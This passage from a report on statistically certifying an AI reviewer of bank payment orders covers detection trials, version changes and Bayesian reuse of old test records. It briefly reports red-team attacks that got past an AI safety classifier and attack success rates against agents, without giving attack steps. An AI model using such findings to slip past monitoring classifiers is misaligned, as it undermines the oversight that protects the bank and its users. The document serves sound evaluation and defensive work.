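so a perfect result shows at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. It is the same calculation that requires 299 defective orders for a 1% miss rate. An inspector who misses one crack needs 46 in total to support the same claim, and one who misses two needs 61.

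The rule works only for cracks of about the same size. An inspector who finds 29 5-mm cracks has shown little about their ability to find 1-mm cracks. If the set mixes sizes, the tester can make the test easier by adding large cracks, just as a developer can make an AI reviewer look better by planting crude forgeries. The rule also often fails good inspectors. One who finds 98% of cracks of the tested size has only a 56% chance of finding 29 in a row.

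The US Department of Defense's handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A, from 2009, recommends estimating a curve across all crack sizes instead. Where the inspector's answer is simply "crack" or "no crack", a common form of the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β ln(*a*)

Here *a* is the size of the crack and *p* is the probability of detecting it. The tester chooses the α and β that best fit the full set of hits and misses. In a made-up example where an inspector finds half of all 1 mm cracks and 90% of 2 mm cracks, the odds of detection rise ninefold with each doubling in size:

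| Crack size | Probability of detection | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 10% | 90% |
| 1 mm | 50% | 50% |
| 2 mm | 90% | 10% |
| 4 mm | 98.8% | 1.2% |

Every crack in the trial helps to locate this curve. A missed 0.7 mm crack, for example, helps show where detection begins to fail. Under the 29-of-29 rule, a miss at the chosen size means failure, and cracks of other sizes don't count. The handbook specifies at least 60 cracks for a curve trial, or 40 if the instrument records signal strength, which gives more information than a yes-or-no result.

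Engineers usually use the trial to estimate *a*₉₀, the crack size with a 90% chance of detection, and *a*₉₀/₉₅, the upper 95% confidence bound on that size. An airline can then schedule inspections on the assumption that a crack smaller than *a*₉₀/₉₅ may have been missed at the last inspection and has been growing since.

To turn the curve into a single miss rate, we need to know the sizes of real cracks. If half of them are 2 mm and half are 4 mm, the inspector in the example misses 5.6% of them. If half are 1 mm and half are 2 mm, the inspector misses 30%.

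The shape of the curve is also an assumption. This one approaches 100% detection as cracks get larger, so it predicts that the inspector will miss only about one 8 mm crack in 700. But an inspector who skips one part in 50 will miss 2% of even the largest cracks. A trial with only a few large cracks may not reveal this, and the fitted curve will then underestimate the miss rate for the cracks that matter most.

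A bank could use the same method for defects that vary by degree. For inflated invoices, testers might plant overcharges from 1% to 100% and plot the reviewer's catch rate against the size of the overcharge. The method is harder to apply to forgeries, which have no obvious measure of difficulty. An AI reviewer's misses may also be unrelated to size. It might catch a 5% overcharge but approve a 50% one because the second invoice includes a plausible explanation.

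### The American bridge inspection study

Inspections can be much less reliable in the field than in a laboratory trial. The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) was the first comprehensive study of how well American bridge inspectors do their work, and it came thirty years after national inspection standards began. Forty-nine inspectors from 25 state agencies took part, using seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania. Each was assigned six routine inspections, two in-depth inspections, and two that followed their own state's procedures. They all had the same tools, and observers recorded how they worked. The researchers also tested the inspectors' eyesight, because almost no state did.

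In a routine inspection, the inspector rates each main part of a bridge from 0 to 9. On average, the inspectors gave the same part four or five different ratings. The researchers predict that 68% of ratings fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. If ratings follow a bell curve with that spread, about three in ten inspectors will give a 5 or better to a part that deserves a 4, which counts as "poor".

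The in-depth inspections measured misses more directly, because the researchers knew where the defects were. According to the Federal Highway Administration, only 3.9% of weld inspections correctly identified signs of cracks, a miss rate of about 96%. When teams surveyed a concrete deck for separated layers, only six of 22 came within five percentage points of the true extent.

The 96% is a true miss rate, but for a narrow set of cases. All the inspectors examined the same bridges, so using more inspectors did not increase the number of cracked welds tested. The result is strong evidence that most inspectors would miss those particular cracks, but much weaker evidence about cracked welds elsewhere. The researchers scored the inspectors' written notes, so a crack that an inspector saw but did not record counted as a miss. This is the right way to count if someone else uses the notes to decide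 on repairs.

The study found that inspectors who noted small, detailed defects on one bridge tended to do so on others, while some inspectors were better at noticing large distortions. Thoroughness, comfort with heights and the use of a flashlight also appeared to be related to the results of in-depth inspections. A single average would hide these differences, which a road agency could use to choose or pair inspectors.

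### Airport screeners

Airports test screeners with planted threats during normal work. In *threat image projection*, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the screen shows that the threat was artificial. If not, the system records a miss and notifies the screener. If a screener sees 600 bags a day and one in 200 has an added threat, the screener is tested on about 300 threats in 100 working days.

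In *covert tests*, officials posing as passengers try to carry imitation weapons or explosives through a checkpoint. The United States once published some results. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that screeners had missed 13% of dangerous objects in tests in 1978 and 20% in 1987.

Later American results are classified, and the best-known figures come from press reports. ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. If that is accurate, the miss rate was 96%, with a two-sided 95% interval from 88% to 99%. In November 2017, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80% in newer tests. The government did not confirm either figure.

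A screener can do well on projected images while the checkpoint does badly in covert tests. Projection tests how well one person reads X-ray images, while a covert test also covers the body scanner, the pat-down and the decisions that follow an alarm. In one of the 2015 attempts, according to ABC News, the tester set off an alarm and was searched, but the screener didn't find the imitation bomb taped to his back. The miss rates of Anthropic's classifier and of auto mode as a whole differ in a similar way.

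Projection and covert tests also use different threats. Projected images come from a library, so regular screeners may come to recognize them, and some may look slightly unnatural. Covert testers can choose hiding places they expect to work. Frequent projected threats also keep screeners alert and make threats less rare, which in itself tends to reduce misses. Projection may therefore underestimate the miss rate for real attacks, while covert tests by people who know the weak points may overestimate it.

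A bank could both plant orders in the reviewer's queue to measure the reviewer and send in a few test frauds from outside, through the supplier portal and past the clerks, to measure the whole payment process. If the outside frauds get through much more often than the planted orders, the weakness is probably in a step the reviewer never sees.

### Which methods give a miss rate

| Method | What it counts | What the result is |
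|---|---|---|
| Audit inspections | Audits with too little evidence | A proxy for misses |
| Restatements and discovered frauds | Misstatements that came to light | A lower limit on the number of misses |
| Monetary unit sampling | Wrong amounts in an account | An upper bound on remaining errors |
| Probability-of-detection trials | Known flaws found and missed | A true miss rate for each size of flaw tested |
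| Bridge study, condition ratings | Disagreement between inspectors | A proxy for misses |
| Bridge study, cracked welds | Known cracks not reported | A true miss rate for those welds |
| Threat image projection | Added images not flagged | A true miss rate for those images |
| Covert tests | Imitation weapons that got through | A true miss rate of the checkpoint for those attempts |

All the true miss rates come from tests in which somebody already knew where the defects were. These rates apply to real defects only as far as the test defects resemble them. Audit inspections examine real work, but they can't show how often the auditor was wrong.

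A lower limit on the miss rate is enough to reject a reviewer. If the bank's reviewer blocked 95 defective orders last year and five misses have since come to light, its miss rate was at least 5%, and any misses still hidden would only make it higher. The bank can tell without a larger audit that the reviewer exceeded the 1% target that year. Even this calculation is impossible for auditors, because the errors they catch are confidential.

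## How version changes reset the record

An AI reviewer's record applies to only one version, a fixed combination of model, instructions, tools and settings. When the bank or its supplier changes any of these, the new version has reviewed no defective orders. If changes are frequent enough, no version lasts long enough to review the number of defective orders needed to support a 1% bound on the miss rate.

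### What counts as a new version

New model weights make a new version, but new instructions can change the miss rate just as much. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, had Claude Opus 4.6 apply an invented certification law with many nested exceptions to 68 cases. It wrongly rejected seven and wrongly approved none. When they instructed it to consider each exemption separately, wrong rejections fell to four, but wrong approvals rose to 20.

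Changing a model's settings can also change its decisions. In another of their tests, GPT-5.4 did no reasoning at its default effort setting and approved an insurance claim that the policy didn't cover. It rejected the same claim at low effort. This is only one case, but the weights were the same both times. A new model can also force a change of settings. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that its newer models reject any non-default value for temperature, which controls how random the answers are, so a bank that had set the temperature to zero could not carry that setting over.

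The information a reviewer receives is also part of its version. After Apollo Research's first round of attacks, Anthropic strengthened auto mode mainly by giving its classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In Apollo's retest, the extra context made the classifier catch many attacks it had previously missed, but also miss a few it had previously caught.

However, a new product release doesn't always change the reviewer. The outside test of Codex in July 2026 used release 0.144.5, and Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists release 0.169.0 on November 13. One addition in that release, tabs for side chats, shouldn't affect what the reviewer approves. But the reviewer's default policy is a file in Codex's code repository, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, so an update to Codex could change it. The bank should therefore list everything that can affect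 a verdict, including the rules that decide which orders reach the reviewer, and start a new record when any item changes.

### When the reviewed systems change

The overall miss rate is the sum of the miss rates for each kind of defect, weighted by that kind's share of all defects, so it can change with the mix of defects even if the reviewer stays the same. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, use such a sum to compare one system's failures in two environments.

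Suppose an AI agent prepares the bank's payment orders from invoices, and the bank replaces it with a better one. The new agent makes far fewer copying errors but accepts as many forged invoices as before:

| | Reviewer's miss rate | Defective orders a year, old agent | Defective orders a year, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying errors | 0.5% | 80 | 8 |
| Forged invoices | 3% | 20 | 20 |
| All defects, old agent | 1.0% | 100 | |
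| All defects, new agent | 2.3% | | 28 |

The bank is safer, because expected escapes fall from 1.0 to 0.64 a year. But its reviewer no longer meets the 1% target. With only 28 defective orders a year, the reviewer would need almost 11 years to see 299 of them. The calculation assumes that the remaining copying errors are no harder to spot than the old ones, which may be wrong if the new agent makes mistakes only on confusing invoices.

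Agents can differ greatly in how often they do something a reviewer should catch. In the July test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on agents without added safeguards succeeded about 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against the Claude models. If a company switched from one to the other, the number of harmful actions from such attacks could change by that factor, even if it kept the same reviewer.

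### Exposure over a version's lifetime

The number of defective cases that a version meets before its replacement is

defective cases met = cases per year × prevalence × lifetime in years

The bank's reviewer receives 100 orders with these errors a year, so a version that lasts six months receives 50. If it misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate is 5.8%. Reaching the 1% target takes three years of traffic. To reach it in six months, the bank would need to handle about six million orders a year at the same prevalence.

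This is the best case, because it assumes that the bank finds out about every defective order. Even then, the bound reaches 5.8% only on the version's last day. Halfway through the six months, the version has reviewed 25 defective orders and the bound is 11%, so for most of that time the bank relies on the version with weaker evidence than the final figure suggests.

### How long models last

Providers publish the dates on which they shut models down. The table below combines the dates that OpenAI had announced by November 2026 with those in Anthropic's list. It counts each lifetime from the date in the model's name and shows how many defective orders the bank's reviewer would meet if it used the model throughout:

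| Model | Shutdown | Lifetime in months | Defective orders | Bound with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | January 2027 | 29 | 244 | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 3 | January 2026 | 22 | 185 | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | January 2027 | 21 | 175 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 | December 2026 | 16 | 134 | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2026 | 14 | 117 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | June 2026 | 13 | 109 | 2.7% |
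| GPT-5.4 nano | April 2027 | 12 | 104 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2026 | 12 | 100 | 3.0% |

None of these models lasts three years. A bank would also get less use out of them than the table shows. If it takes three months to approve GPT-5 and switches to its successor a month before the shutdown, it can use the model for 12 months rather than 16.

A bank may be able to keep a model longer. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, though a custom version of an OpenAI model shuts down along with the model it came from. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they host, and a bank that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can decide when to retire it. But an old model may be a worse reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at judging what the user had intended.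 A bank that keeps an old model to preserve its record may therefore have better evidence about its misses, but more of them.

The notice period limits how much a bank can learn about the replacement while the old model is still running. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its general models and three for specialized variants, but says it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. If the bank runs the replacement alongside the old version from the day of the announcement, it will see 50 defective orders in six months but only about 16 in 60 days. Even if the replacement catches all 16, the bank can only conclude that its miss rate is below 17%.

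OpenAI advises running representative requests through both models when migrating and comparing the results. This is almost useless for bounding misses, though sensible for most software, because a representative sample of 1,000 payment orders has less than a 10% chance of containing even one defective order.

Test tools have shutdown dates too. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service and its store of reusable prompts to close on November 30, 2026, so the bank should keep its own copies of its test cases and instructions.

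### How long deployed reviewers last

A reviewer can change well before its model is retired. Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort when Trębacz and colleagues published its recall figures on April 30, 2026, a week after its release. Trajectory Labs then tested the Codex release current on July 17. By the time Anthropic published those results on August 7, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review.

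The April version therefore lasted at most a little over three months. At the bank's rate, it would have reviewed about 27 defective orders in that time. If it had missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 10.5%. The July result described a version that OpenAI had already replaced by the day the result came out.

Customers also can't easily find out what replaced it. In *Белешке о издању*, the Serbian edition of its release notes, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex on August 31 for users who sign in with ChatGPT. The notice covers the models users choose for their own work and doesn't mention the reviewer.

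### Changes under an unchanged name

A product or model can change versions while keeping the same name. On April 16, 2026, OpenAI replaced the fixed name "gpt-5.4" in the reviewer's code with "codex-auto-review". *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), a blog post about this change, explains that OpenAI can now switch the underlying model on its own servers, try different models on different users, and switch back, without an update on the customer's side. In the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer asked which model was behind the name, and the reply only repeated the name.

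Other providers do this openly. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced that the snapshot behind the name GPT-5-Codex would be "regularly updated". Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft planned to automatically upgrade some of its customers' GPT-4o installations from March 9, 2026.

Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes how GitHub changed two tiers of its AI code reviewer, Lite and Balanced, without renaming them. Lite now combines four reviewers by vote, so a bug that only one of them spots may not be reported to the customer. If a customer spent months counting what Lite missed before the change, that count applies to a reviewer that no longer exists. GitHub's experiments with the two tiers also covered 1.4 million proposed code changes, some from outside the company, so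 customers on the same tier may have had different reviewers at the same time.

Simpson and colleagues measured changes that nobody had announced. They ran the same cases with the same instructions and test program in March and April 2026:

| Model and test | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, certification law | 61 of 68 correct | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, certification law | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
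| GPT-5.4, construction insurance | 56 of 58 | 58 of 58 |

The differences for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 are small enough to be chance, but the difference for Opus is not. In March, Simpson and colleagues ran each of Opus's seven failed cases ten times, and it got all 70 attempts wrong. Ten failures in a row are compatible with at most a 26% chance of success on a case. Even if all seven cases had that chance, Opus would get six or more right in only about one run in 600.

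Something had changed, but the data can't show whether it was the weights, the serving software, a default setting or the researchers' own test program. They had previously reported a score of 27% for GPT-5.3, then corrected it to 64% after finding that their program had cut off some answers. By April OpenAI had withdrawn that model, so they couldn't repeat the test. They also work for Aethis, which sells a rule-based alternative to such models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the models are unstable.

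Faults in serving software can have the same effect. In September 2025, Anthropic's engineers reported that three infrastructure bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks, while customers kept using the same model names. One bug sent requests to servers configured for a different purpose.

### Detecting an unannounced change

The first protection is to use a model's dated name where the provider offers one. "gpt-5-2025-08-07" refers to a single snapshot, whereas a general name may later refer to a newer one. Using the dated name protects against planned replacements, but not against faults in the serving software. Users of a reviewer like Auto-review can't do this, because the supplier chooses the model.

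The bank therefore also needs a scheduled check that runs the same set of cases every week and compares the verdicts with those from the version's first day. If a change reverses 2% of verdicts on cases like these, a set of 149 independent cases has a 95% chance of showing at least one reversal. With a weekly check, about two defective orders will pass through a changed reviewer before the bank can notice the change.

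AI models don't always give the same answer twice, so the bank has to run the set several times at the start to find out which verdicts are stable. The set should include both cases the reviewer reliably gets right and cases it reliably gets wrong. The seven cases that Claude Opus 4.6 always failed in March would have revealed the change in April, even though the model had improved. The bank also has to keep its own test program unchanged, or it may mistake a fault in the program for a change in the reviewer.

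A reversal is reason for the bank to investigate, and to start a new record if the reviewer has changed. A lack of reversals is weaker evidence that the reviewer is the same. For example, if an update affects only forged consulting invoices and the set contains none, the weekly check won't detect it.

### When past use counts as evidence

IEC 61508, the safety standard for protection systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use. Under this rule, the bank's record would no longer count as evidence once the model, the instructions or the mix of orders changed.

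Salako and colleagues suggest that one could reasonably call this "too Draconian". They agree that after a change, the old cases are no longer a sample of what the new system will do. But they argue that the old record is still relevant, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. It is hard to work out how much less the old record should count. Ignoring it does the most harm where evidence is already scarce, as it is for the bank.

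Some changes can hardly do any harm. Suppose the bank leaves its reviewer as it is and adds a second one that can also block orders. Every order that gets past both must also have got past the first, so the combined system can miss only orders that the first would have missed alone. Under the strict rule the bank would still have to start again from zero. (GitHub's voting arrangement is different, because there the other reviewers can overrule one that has found a defect.)

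The strict rule is easier to justify when someone changes the AI reviewer itself. An engineer who replaces a valve can usually say what else the replacement might affect, but nobody could have predicted from the wording of Simpson and colleagues' new instructions that they would cause 20 wrong approvals. Even auto mode's successful update would be a problem for a reviewer with a 1% target, because missing 2% of the attacks it used to catch would alone put its miss rate at about twice the target. Those attacks were designed to get through, so the loss on ordinary cases may be smaller, but the bank would have to test for that. The developer also has an incentive to describe every change as small.

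A sensible default is to give the old version's record no credit unless someone can explain why the change can't have added misses or can justify partial credit statistically.

### Agreeing changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses a different question, whether a manufacturer may change a medical device without applying again. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve *predetermined change control plans*. In the plan for an AI-based device, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what results it will require, and what risks the changes carry. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

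The bank could write a similar plan with its supplier. A new model would go live only after it had blocked all of 299 fresh defective orders and kept false alarms below 0.5%. Both sides would set these conditions before seeing any results, so neither could relax them after a disappointing test. The supplier would know what it had to show, and the bank could adopt better models without negotiating each time.

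Testing four updates a year would take 1,196 fresh defective orders, twelve times as many as arrive in the bank's traffic, so nearly all of them would have to be planted. The chance that at least one update passes by luck also grows with each test, reaching 19% over four updates if each has a true miss rate of exactly 1%.

A plan also works only if the supplier controls its changes and announces them. A device manufacturer decides when to update its own software, but the bank's supplier may depend on a model that another company can replace without notice. The plan should therefore require a fixed model and specify what happens if the weekly check finds an unannounced change. For example, the bank could send all orders above a certain value to clerks until the reviewer passes a new test.

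The FDA's approach and the IEC rule are compatible. The bank can refuse to count the old version's record and still agree in advance on the test the new version must pass.

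## Using an old version's record as evidence for a new one

Suppose the bank's old reviewer caught all 1,000 defective orders in its record, most of them planted, and the new version has caught all 100 it has faced so far. Whether the new version meets the 1% target depends on how the bank treats the old version's 1,000 cases. From strictest to loosest, it has four options:

| Treatment of the old record | Assumption | Upper bound for the new version |
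|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | The old results are irrelevant to the new version | 3.0% |
| Discount it, for example to one-tenth | Ten old cases are worth one new case | 1.5% |
| Treat the versions as a family | All versions' miss rates come from one distribution | Depends on how much past versions differed |
| Pool the two records | Both versions have the same miss rate | 0.3% |

Pooling assumes that the update made no difference, which is what the bank needs to find out. It can also hide evidence of a problem. If the new version had missed five of its 100 cases, the pooled record would contain five misses in 1,100 cases, and the upper bound would still be just under 1%. The bound from the new version's record alone would be about 10%.

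### Discounting the old record

The usual way to give old cases partial credit is the *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (2000). If the miss rate is *m*, the probability that the old version catches all 1,000 cases is (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The power prior raises this probability to a power *w* between 0 and 1. With *w* = 0.1, it becomes (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰, the same as for 100 clean cases. Multiplying by (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰ for the new version's own 100 clean cases gives (1 − *m*)²⁰⁰, so the bank has the equivalent of 200 clean cases and an upper bound of 1.5%.

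Old misses shrink in the same proportion. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* gives the formula for a drug trial in children that borrows from an earlier trial in adults. In the bank's terms, if its initial prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, and the old version missed *k* of *n* cases, the discounted prior is a beta distribution with parameters

*a* + *wk* and *b* + *w*(*n* − *k*)

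At a weight of 0.1, one miss in 1,000 old cases counts as a tenth of a miss in 100.

With a weight of 0.2, the bound falls just below 1%, so the bank could certify the new version after 100 clean cases instead of 299. But a version with a true miss rate of exactly 1% has a 37% chance of catching 100 defective orders in a row, compared with a 5% chance of catching 299. The shorter test protects the bank only if the old record makes such a version unlikely. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* finds that borrowing old data typically can't improve a good candidate's chance of passing if the risk of passing a bad one has to stay fixed.

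### Choosing the weight

The result depends heavily on a number that the bank has to choose. *Augmenting Treatment Arms With External Data Through Propensity‐Score Weighted Power Priors* acknowledges that it is unclear how to choose this number, although the method is common in medicine. For example, *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology* describes how cancer researchers use the method to share results between groups of patients on different doses.

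Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best weight for someone who already knows how much the two versions differ. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*. For an old miss rate *m*₀ and a new one *m*₁, it is

*D* = *m*₀ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁) + (1 − *m*₀) ln((1 − *m*₀)/(1 − *m*₁))

If the old record has *N* cases, the number *E* that the bank should count is given by

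1/*E* = 1/*N* + 2*D*

However long the old record is, *E* can never exceed 1/(2*D*). For an old version with a true miss rate of 0.1%, the formula gives:

| True miss rate of the new version | Value of 1,000 old cases | Most that any old record can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 cases | No limit |
| 0.2% | about 620 | about 1,630 |
| 0.5% | about 170 | about 210 |
| 1% | about 70 | about 74 |

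If the update raised the miss rate to 1%, even a million old cases would be worth only 74 new ones. But the bank can't look up the weight without knowing the new miss rate, and if it knew that, it wouldn't need the old record. The figures are also rough, because Reznik's formula is an approximation that he checked against exact results for rates between 20% and 50%, far above a good reviewer's miss rate.

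Reznik aims for accurate prediction on average, which depends little on the exact weight, so an estimate of *D* within a factor of ten is good enough. Certification requires a much more precise weight, because doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 turns a failure into a pass.

One version of the method estimates the weight from the data by giving it a prior and updating that prior according to how well the two records agree. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) show in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that agreement hardly changes the weight. In their example, two drug trials had almost identical results, 71.5% and 70.9%. They began by treating all weights from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the average weight was 0.5. Even with perfect agreement and unlimited new data, the average would rise only to about 0.6.

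The bank's data are no more informative about the weight. At a weight of one-tenth, the old version's record counts as 100 clean cases, and the chance that the new version's 100 cases are all clean is 50%. At full weight, the record counts as 1,000 clean cases, and the chance is 91%. The new version's clean result is therefore less than twice as likely at full weight as at one-tenth, although the bound falls from 1.5% at one-tenth to 0.3% at full weight. If the bank expressed its ignorance of the weight by treating all weights as equally likely, its bound would be about 0.7%, and it would certify the new version largely because of that assumption.

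Shen (2023) proves in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that, as the data grow, the estimated weight goes to zero if the two sources differ at all, but doesn't go to one if they match. Reznik thinks the weight should go to zero when the sources differ, because a weight that shrinks as the old record grows can keep the number of borrowed cases constant. In his view, only the failure to reach full weight loses information. For the bank, this means that data can provide a reason not to borrow but can't justify borrowing heavily. The bank has to justify the weight by what it knows about the update, and agree on it before the test.

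### Treating versions as a family

A *hierarchical model* estimates how much versions differ instead of relying on a chosen weight. It treats each version's miss rate as a draw from one distribution for the whole family. The bank estimates that distribution from past versions and uses it as the prior for the next one, just as the spread among radiologists can serve as a prior for one radiologist.

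Suppose the bank knew that its versions' miss rates averaged 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and that most were close to zero while a few were much higher. That prior would be worth about 200 clean cases, so 100 clean cases from the new version would be enough for a 1% bound.

The bank is unlikely to know the standard deviation, because it has had only a few versions. Pawel and colleagues explain that information about how data sets differ comes from having more data sets, not more cases in each one. With five past versions, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even if the bank knew all five miss rates exactly and they followed a bell curve.

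A simpler calculation treats whole versions as test cases. Call a version bad if its miss rate is above 1%, and suppose none of the past versions was bad. The equation for clean cases then bounds the share of bad versions among those the developer releases:

| Past versions, none of them bad | Upper bound on the share of bad versions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

More orders per version would make the bank surer that each old version was good, but wouldn't improve any of these bounds. At two versions a year, accumulating 59 versions would take about 30 years.

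Engineers have proposed such models for safety systems in nuclear plants. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes two drawbacks. The assessor has to state a prior for the whole family, which is even harder than stating one for a single system. The old systems also have to be similar enough to the new one, which is often hard to show for software. If the bank switches to another company's model, it can hardly claim that the new reviewer belongs to the same family.

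Giving the old version's record a fixed, reduced weight doesn't avoid these problems. For data that follow a bell curve, each weight corresponds exactly to a particular amount of variation between versions, so a bank that chooses a weight is also guessing how much its versions vary.

### Confidence that the new version is no worse

Littlewood and colleagues start from a claim that people already make informally, that a replacement is not worse than the system it replaces. French railway law, for instance, requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, doesn't ask for a complete prior. The assessor makes a few statements that the evidence can support, and the method finds the worst result that any prior consistent with them could give. For a replaced reviewer, the statements contain three numbers:

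- *p*, a miss rate that the old version probably meets
- α, the probability that it doesn't meet it
- *c*, the probability that the new version's miss rate is no higher than the old one's

Take *p* = 0.1%, α = 1% and *c* = 90%. The probability that the old version meets 0.1% and the new one is no worse is at least 90% − 1% = 89%. If both are true, the new version's miss rate is at most 0.1%. Nothing in the three numbers limits the miss rate in the remaining 11%, so the worst case is that the reviewer then misses everything. Its expected miss rate is

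0.89 × 0.1% + 0.11 × 100% = 11%

or, in general, 1 − (*c* − α)(1 − *p*). If the bank doubts the old version as much as it trusts the improvement, so that α equals *c*, the result is 100%.

The 11% is high because the new version hasn't yet faced a single case. A reviewer that misses everything can't catch ten defective orders in a row, so a short clean test lowers the figure quickly:

| Clean cases for the new version | Worst-case expected miss rate | Worst-case 95% bound |
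|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.19% |

Littlewood and colleagues calculate the expected miss rate, which is an average over all the rates the bank considers possible. The last column instead shows a bound, the miss rate that the bank can be 95% sure the reviewer doesn't exceed, calculated with the same worst-case reasoning. After ten clean cases, the expected rate is already below the 1% target but the bound is 8.3%, so a bank that mistook the expected rate for the bound would certify its reviewer after ten cases.

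The expected rate is useful for estimating average losses. Certification needs the bound, and the bank has to calculate it separately. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that the prior that gives the worst answer to one question generally isn't the one that gives the worst answer to another. (All of these figures also treat the cases as independent, an assumption that Salako and Zhao relax in their own use of the method.)

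Neither column can fall below 0.1%, however long the test, because the bank's three numbers are consistent with a prior in which no version has a miss rate below 0.1%. Under that prior, a clean test can convince the bank that the new version's miss rate is as low as 0.1%, but no lower.

The bank's actual record doesn't support such strong statements about the old version. To be 99% sure of a miss rate below 0.1%, it would need about 4,600 clean cases. Its 1,000 clean cases support 99% confidence in a miss rate below 0.46%. With *p* at 0.46% and α at 1%, the test that the new version needs for a 1% bound depends on *c*:

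| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 90% | 157 |
| 80% | 298 |
| 50% | 549 |

At 80% confidence, the old record saves the bank almost no test cases compared with the usual 299, and at 50% the bank would do better to ignore it. At 99%, the bank needs no test because it has already assumed what the test was meant to show. At 90% confidence, with the new version's 100 clean cases, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1.3%. A power prior would need to give the old record a weight of about 0.13 to produce the same bound.

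### Why the old version's distribution is an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues warn that using a bank's beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the bank is rightly certain that the new version is no worse.

A made-up example shows how. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 90% chance that the old version's miss rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The new version would have the same miss rate in the good case but only 2% in the bad one, so it can't be worse. Both versions then catch 50 defective orders in a row:

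| Expected miss rate | Before the test | After 50 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's distribution as the prior | 1.09% | 0.11% |
| Prior that includes the improvement | 0.29% | 0.18% |

The new version is the better reviewer, and its expected miss rate before the test is lower. But a clean test is less reassuring for the new version, because the improvement has made its bad case harder to detect. In the old version's bad case, the reviewer misses 10% of defects and would almost never catch 50 in a row, so a clean test nearly rules that case out. In the new version's bad case, the reviewer misses 2% and would catch 50 in a row 36% of the time.

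The effect is small in short tests. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old version's miss rate averages 0.1% and the new version is certainly no worse. After 1,000 clean cases, the worst-case expected miss rate is only about 6% higher than the rate calculated from the old version's distribution. After 100,000 clean cases, it is nearly three times as high. In tests the size of the bank's, treating a 90% chance of no harm as a certainty is a more serious mistake.

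### Believing that the old version was perfect

The lower limit disappears if the bank thinks the old version's miss rate may have been exactly zero. Suppose the bank gives this a 50% chance and keeps the first set of numbers (*p* = 0.1%, α = 1%, *c* = 90%). The chance that both versions have a miss rate of zero is then at least 40%, and it rises with each clean case. After ten clean cases, the belief makes almost no difference to the worst-case expected miss rate. After 1,000, that rate is 0.036%, about a third of what it would be without the belief, and after 10,000 it is 0.004%.

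Littlewood and colleagues think some confidence in perfection can be justified in a number of practical situations. Salako and colleagues give the example of software for a reactor protection system, which may be simple enough to contain no faults. An AI reviewer that faces forgers is a poor candidate for such confidence. It may be reasonable for a fixed rule in the payment system, such as one that blocks every payment to an account outside an approved list, but only for the defects the rule covers.

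The bank can lower the limit without believing in perfection by stating its beliefs about the old version in more detail. In Littlewood and colleagues' example with a full distribution for the old version's miss rate, averaging 0.1%, and 90% confidence in the new one, the limit is about 0.01%. The old version has a 10% chance of having a miss rate below that. But the bank would have to defend the shape of the whole distribution, which the method was meant to avoid.

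### What supports a claim of improvement

In their 2021 extension of the method, Salako and colleagues work out confidence in a stated limit rather than an expected failure rate. They also ask what evidence could justify the claim that a new situation is no worse than an old one, whether the system or its environment has changed. They describe six kinds, given here with possible equivalents for the bank:

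| Evidence | Equivalent for the bank | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
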